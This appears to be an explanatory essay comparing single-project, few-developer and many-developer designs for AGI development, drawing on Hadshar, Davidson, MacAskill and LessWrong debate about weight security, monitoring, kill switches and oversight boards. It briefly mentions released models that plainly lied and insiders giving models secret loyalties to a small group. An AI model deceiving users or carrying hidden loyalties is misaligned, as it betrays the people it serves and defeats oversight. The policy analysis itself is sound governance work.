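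Hadshar and Davidson think that centralising development is more likely to keep model weights from criminals and small states than from China. Stronger defences would stop less capable thieves, but China has the skill to keep trying and would have more reason to. They also think that the US government could provide or require strong security at several companies. Doing so would remove most of the security argument for a single project, though they concede that officials might struggle to check compliance.

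### Rivals as critics and as a yardstick

Few people outside frontier companies can tell whether a company's safety claims are true. Rival developers can, and they gain from exposing false ones. Hadshar and Davidson expect competitors to scrutinise each other's systems and to publish safety research to look more responsible. If there were only one project, most of the people able to recognise malpractice in it would be its own staff.

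Rivals are also useful for comparison. Suppose a developer's monitoring catches 80 percent of the attacks that testers stage against it, and its managers insist that nobody could do better. An inspector who sees only this developer can't easily dispute that. If a second developer with similar models catches 95 percent, the inspector knows that the first can improve and can ask it to copy the method. Davidson made the same point about safe development generally in the LessWrong discussion, writing that once one company has found a commercially viable way to do it, excuses won't work for the others.

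His main critic there hadn't seen much of this. The critic said that companies' published safety policies were weak, that some frontier developers had none, and that little of the safety research companies shared was directly useful in products. The critic also doubted that companies would give valuable methods to competitors. In 2025 the critic added that companies had released models that plainly lied, and that customers, including the critic, had used them anyway because they were more capable. Davidson agreed that this was evidence against relying on customers, but he didn't expect an ordinary government project to do much better.

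There has been at least one clear case of imitation since then, when OpenAI promised to match Anthropic on embedded evaluators. But promises are easy to make, and comparing companies only helps if evaluators use similar tests at each one. Two or three developers would be enough for a comparison, so this argument counts strongly against a single project but only weakly against a small field.

### If one project bets on the wrong method

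Researchers don't yet know which methods will keep very capable AI under control. If one project picks a method that fails without anyone noticing, every copy of its model will have the same fault. With several developers, some might choose a better method.

The critic on LessWrong drew the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. The critic compares building an AGI to drawing from an urn of safe and dangerous systems. More projects mean more draws, whether or not the projects are racing. One dangerous system might be enough for a catastrophe, because the critic thinks it is easier to destroy humanity than to protect it. As with undetected breaches, the risk grows with the number of projects. If each project has a 5 percent chance of producing a dangerous system, the chance of at least one is 14 percent with three projects and 26 percent with six.

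Hadshar and Davidson replied that more projects also mean more attempts at making AI safe. Davidson argued that one good project could find a method that works, prove that ordinary training produces dangerous systems, or set a standard that others could feasibly follow. In his example, a single project has a two-in-five chance of solving the problem. The table extends this to several projects, each with the same independent chance.

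| Projects | At least one succeeds | All succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 16% |
| 5 | 92% | 1% |

Five projects are much safer than one if a single success is enough to protect everyone, but far more dangerous if a single failure is enough to ruin everyone. With two projects, the comparison depends on what happens when one succeeds and the other fails. Two projects are better than one if those cases end well more than half of the time, whatever each project's chance of success. Racing raises this threshold. If competition cut each project's chance of success from 40 to 30 percent, about three-quarters of those cases would have to end well.

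Davidson expects a good project to outweigh a bad one for now and the next few years, but thinks this could reverse once AI can design weapons that could end the world. He later wrote that two projects are probably better than one, and probably better than six. This is an informal judgement, but it is the closest anyone in the debate comes to naming a best number.

A single project could try several safety methods itself. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends giving each line of safety research its own team, because nobody knows which will succeed. The teams would still answer to the same leaders, who would decide which method to use and might stop funding the others.

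Fusion research may be an example of this. One LessWrong commenter argued that progress slowed after funders put most of their money into tokamaks, large ring-shaped reactors, and neglected designs that might have worked better. Others replied that fusion had to wait for better materials and electronics, and that its difficulty caused the centralisation. They didn't settle the question.

The commenter who raised fusion thought that a single AI project would also slow progress a great deal. Anyone who wants more time for safety research might welcome a slowdown, but it would undermine the argument that pooling creates a longer lead.

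### Who could still stop a single project?

According to Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a private company would be less likely than a government project to end up ruling the world, because the company's own government has far more force, can monitor it and can take it over. A national project removes this check because the government would have to restrain itself, though other countries could still threaten war or withhold parts that chip factories need.

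Hadshar and Davidson describe how concentrating development in a single project could weaken control inside the country. A company with competitors has to sell its best models to keep up, so others get similar tools, whereas a single project could keep its best models for itself. It would also be closer to the government than any of several companies, because it wouldn't have to share the president's attention with rivals. Insiders could more easily give its models secret loyalties, meaning hidden tendencies to serve the developers or a small group, because fewer independent experts would be able to find them.

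In reply, supporters of a single project could build checks into it. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should centralise, but she drew on interviews with experts to propose safeguards in case it does:

- Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or refuse the training of new models.
- A team separate from the managers would estimate the chance of a catastrophe at each checkpoint.
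- The project could continue past a checkpoint only after showing that the next stage was safe.
- Both technical staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause.
- Staff could raise safety concerns through a representative who kept their names secret, and the channel would have to resolve the concern instead of just recording it.

These measures would help with honest mistakes. A board that could refuse a training run would have more control over the project than any outsider has over OpenAI or Anthropic today. But Hadshar and Davidson asked what would stop a project from ignoring its checks once it became extremely powerful, and hadn't seen a convincing answer. Competitors limit a company's power whether or not anyone wants them to, but a government that wrote the rules for its own project could rewrite them.

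### A joint project with several governments

Sharing control among countries is one way to make those rules harder to rewrite. William MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) sets out a detailed version modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) argues that Intelsat is a better precedent than the Manhattan Project because customers will probably use AGI mainly for commercial purposes.

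The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would need the project's permission to train any model using more than 10²⁷ operations, ten times the Illinois threshold, and would have to accept oversight of the training. The project would hire one or more companies to build its own models.

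The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, enough to decide most questions alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, so the United States would need the support of at least five of the other eight. Major decisions include when to release a model and what values to train into it. Starting a larger training run isn't listed as a major decision, although the members would have to approve the general safety policy by a two-thirds vote.

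MacAskill adds physical checks. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to switches that could shut them down. If engineers can make it work, the project would also encrypt the model's weights and split them among the founders, so that no one could use them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. These measures would protect against seizure by the American government better than a written rule would. But more governments would have to keep the secret, which MacAskill considers a drawback of his plan.

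The project would fund training runs three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, in exchange for a lead large enough to allow pauses. This is a gamble on how China responds, since it could join later but would not be a founder. He tentatively prefers this plan to the alternatives, but worries that the project would be more bureaucratic, make worse decisions and concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would.

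Other proposals for international AI development wouldn't reduce the number of developers. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) recommends that middle powers share the cost of pre-training to reach the frontier, which would add a competitor. *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* favours one or more regulated companies that investors anywhere can buy into, and suggests resisting nationalisation. Foreign investors would share in the profits, but owning part of a company is a much weaker check on it than being able to turn off its data centres.

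### Three designs compared

A government that wants safer development could choose one project, a few licensed developers, or many developers under a common rule that limits speed and sets safety duties. The table compares the three.

| | One project | A few licensed developers | Many developers under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | Ends at home, but may speed up abroad | Continues unless licences also limit speed | Slows if inspectors can enforce the rule |
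| Inspection | One organisation to learn, but the government inspects itself | Few companies, and inspectors can compare them | Most comparisons, and most work |
| Security of weights | Strongest defence and heaviest attacks | Good if the government helps each company | Uneven, with the weakest developers exposed |
| Correction | Depends on the project's own board, Congress or partner states | The regulator can suspend one and rely on the others | Stopping one developer costs little, but finding every offender is hard |

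The first design relies on the good behaviour of whoever runs the project. The third relies most on enforcement, and its small developers might be unable to afford the security a dangerous model needs.

Hadshar and Davidson suggest preventing a race to the bottom among several developers by requiring each to get a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model. But a few licensed companies could capture that body or agree to hide a weakness they share, and no licence condition fully prevents that.

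Hadshar and Davidson's ideas for stopping one company from getting too far ahead show how these aims conflict. They suggest making the leader sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. Effective computing power counts better methods as well as more chips. If the computing power used in training grows fourfold a year and better methods multiply that by 2.8, a tenfold gap equals about 11 months of progress, so no rival would be much more than a year behind. But a company with a shorter lead has less time for caution, and selling the weights would give thieves more places to steal them from.

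The designs also differ in how easily a government could reverse them. It could license several developers now and merge them later if competition proved too dangerous. Splitting up a single project would be harder, because its staff would all know the same methods and the people in charge would have to give up their control.
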